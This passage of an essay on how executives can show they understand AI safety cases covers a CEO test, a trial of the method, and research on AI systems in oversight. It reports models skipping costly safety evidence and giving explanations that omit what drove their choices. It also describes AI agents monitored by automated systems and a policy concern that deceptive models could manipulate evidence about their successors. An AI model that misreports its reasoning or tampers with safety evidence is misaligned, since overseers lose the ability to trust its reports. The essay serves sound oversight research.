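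The decision-maker then writes a personal statement claiming that she understands all this well enough to decide. To support the claim, she has to show that she can explain the case, reason about it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether her decision depends on it. For example, she can leave the inner workings of Heron's classifier to the engineers if she knows how often it fails, but she needs to know that nobody has finished testing the repair to Heron's safeguards.

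### Five questions for a chief executive

The questions below adapt Barrett and colleagues' sample tests to Heron. Suppose the chief executive is about to accept the risk team's advice to open the model to 200 vetted security companies on 12 May and to everyone on 16 June.

| Ability | What it covers | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | The safety argument | Without notes, tell the head of customer support why these 200 companies can have Heron on 12 May. | Heron could do serious harm, so we are relying on vetting, safeguards and our power to cut users off. We are still waiting for a test of the latest repair. |
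| Reason | The decision | Which fact on the page could we delete without affecting your choice? | The security work for the weights. We have the engineers we need, and the work is the same under every option. |
| Predict | The system in its setting | The classifier flags twice as many conversations as we forecast. What do we run out of? | Computing power for screening, because we would need 6% of serving capacity and have 4%. Reviewers would fall behind too. |
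| Challenge | The safety argument | We have put a mistake in your copy of the page. Can you find it? | It says the outside team has approved the repair, but the result is not due until 18 May. |
| Revise | The framing | What could persuade you that we are choosing between the wrong options? | If most customers only want to check their own code, we could build a version that does nothing else. |

An unexpected answer may be right, since the chief executive may have noticed something her staff missed. If she can't answer, someone should explain the point to her before she signs.

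Barrett and colleagues left some of their sample tests for decision-makers to mark themselves and others for the project group to judge. Employees would find it hard to fail their own chief executive, so a member of the board's safety committee or an outside evaluator would be a better choice to ask the questions.

### One trial, without real executives

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robot company that wants an AI coding agent to write its robots' software. A team of four played both the experts who prepare the analysis and the executive who decides. They started from DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5, which Barrett had already reviewed, and found that it did not transfer because it covered use inside Google. The earlier review had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

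The work changed the decision. The team could not justify letting the agent write robot software, so it added controls to the plan and narrowed the question to whether the company should keep paying to develop them. The comparison with outside knowledge was also useful, because British guidance on threats from a company's own employees led the team to realise that it had not considered whether the AI might influence human staff.

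Team members also found gaps in their own understanding of the case, although they had built it themselves. In the statement on the decision, one member reported not understanding at all where the safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from or what would be lost by delaying, and noted that the decision depended on both. Another member distrusted how complete the argument seemed, because a polished case can make people feel that they understand it before they do.

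This is encouraging but weak evidence. The team devised tests for the executive but never ran them, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish understanding from memorization. No real decision-maker took part. The trial also had no second team working with an ordinary safety case for comparison, so 12 weeks of careful thought might have exposed the same gaps without the new method.

### Do AI models look for safety evidence?

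An executive without time to read everything might ask an AI model to read it for her, but this helps only if the model opens the right documents. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models would do so. Each model played a professional about to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could look at safety evidence first or launch immediately. Launching earned 100 points if the system succeeded and lost 150 if it failed, while cancelling earned nothing.

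Tafveez created 900 scenarios and ran each model through all of them five times. The scenarios varied the field, the chance of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its likely severity, and how the model could find the evidence. Looking cost between 0 and 60 points, or in some scenarios risked getting the project cancelled. When the prompt offered a named safety report, the models chose to look at it this often:

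| Model | Overall | Negligible problem | Severe problem | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly always | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The models responded strongly to how bad a problem might be, but much less to how likely it was. Suppose a problem would certainly make the launch fail, and reading the report first would save 150 points whenever there was one. The report would then be worth 15 points at a 10% chance of a problem and 105 at a 70% chance, so a model should buy it for 30 points only at 70%. The models' explanations nearly always included this kind of calculation, but their choices followed it only loosely. The averages exaggerate this fault somewhat, because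 they include trivial problems, such as a mislabelled setting, whose likelihood should hardly matter.

The models looked much less often when looking lost them points. In 50 selected scenarios, all four models always looked when looking lost them no points and created no duties. When it lost them 60 points, Opus 4.8 looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%.

People sometimes avoid information because knowing it would oblige them to act. Tafveez found little sign of this in the models. Even o3, the model most easily deterred from looking at evidence, reacted mainly to the threat of losing the launch. It looked 40% of the time when the evidence was free but might lead to delay or cancellation, and 86% of the time when the evidence created a duty to fix problems but did not threaten cancellation.

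The models' explanations often omitted what had influenced their decisions. In cases where a model had skipped the evidence, Tafveez changed the prompt to mention a possible report instead of scattered records. This reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change.

A company that uses AI models as staff should therefore not let them choose whether to consult the evidence. It can give them a list of documents to open every time, and log what they open automatically instead of asking them what they read. Someone should also read their recommendations closely. Each of the four models called for a halt in at least 88% of the cases that needed one, but when GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.8 proposed a partial fix, they usually didn't specify anything that a person could later check.

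The study did not test whether the models would detect on their own that something was missing, because its prompts mentioned that evidence was available. It also did not include newer models such as Astra.

Tafveez cannot show how a human board would behave. Directors can demand more work, question people face to face and worry about lawsuits. They may also have a motive to avoid asking about flaws, which Tafveez hardly found in the models, because a director who never asks can later claim not to have known.

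### When a model helps to assess itself

Developers also use their models to produce evidence about those same models. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings.

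It makes sense to use AI for this analysis because people could not read all the records. Asking staff also has problems. METR criticised the employee survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

But if Claude misunderstands a task, it could do the task badly and then rate the result wrongly for the same reason. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. As a simple check, people could rate a random sample of 500 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for embedded outside evaluators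 to monitor figures like these.

Anthropic also depends on automated systems to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. Mint reports that one system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. About 50 of the most worrying, or one in 2,000, reach a person. If reviewers tell an executive that they found nothing alarming in the past month, they are relying on about 200 cases that automated systems selected.

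Anthropic's policy describes a worse situation that could arise once AI can automate research, in which models do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and are also very good at deception. The policy recommends that developers then examine carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because models may have manipulated it. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to do it alone. Even before then, the policy notes, models in heavy use inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence about their successors.

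Outside experts can check such evidence, but may not reach a clear answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A minister reading that version would have to take METR's word for the conclusions, but would at least learn that the experts were unsure.

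### Trusting experts, and the cost of delay

One view is that a good leader chooses good experts and believes them, and that giving the leader an exam wastes time. Chief executives routinely delegate technical judgements. The head of an airline, for example, does not recalculate the strength of the wings before buying a plane.

Barrett and colleagues accept much of this. In their method, a decision-maker can rely on someone else's understanding if she knows what part it plays in the argument and can say why she trusts that person. Approval from the company's own biologists would be a poor reason, and a better one would be that three virologists who own no shares in the company tried to prove it wrong. The head of an airline can also rely on regulators and decades of accident records, but an AI company's chief executive has much less outside support for her trust.

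Trust can also fail when it passes through a chain of people. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who defers to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If the engineers took their conclusion from an AI-written summary they did not check, all of them have approved something nobody understood. People can make this mistake without AI, as when the Nimrod's independent adviser approved work it had not properly checked. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive could show that such a chain is sound. She could start by tracing one important claim to whoever saw the raw results and asking how they know it is true.

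The concern about delay is harder to dismiss. The trial took 12 weeks and still left parts of the analysis undone, while OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its first public warning. Few developers would accept the full method for an ordinary release, though it might suit a rare, irreversible decision such as publishing a powerful model's weights. The five questions about Heron might take half a day to prepare and an hour of the chief executive's time. Staff could ask them while other tests were running, so the launch would not have to be delayed.

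A short test has other weaknesses. Staff could coach the chief executive, a confident speaker might do better than a careful thinker, and directors might ask fewer questions of someone who had passed. Nobody has measured whether leaders who pass make better decisions. But even a crude test could catch a chief executive who was about to approve Heron because they wrongly believed the outside team had already tested the repair.
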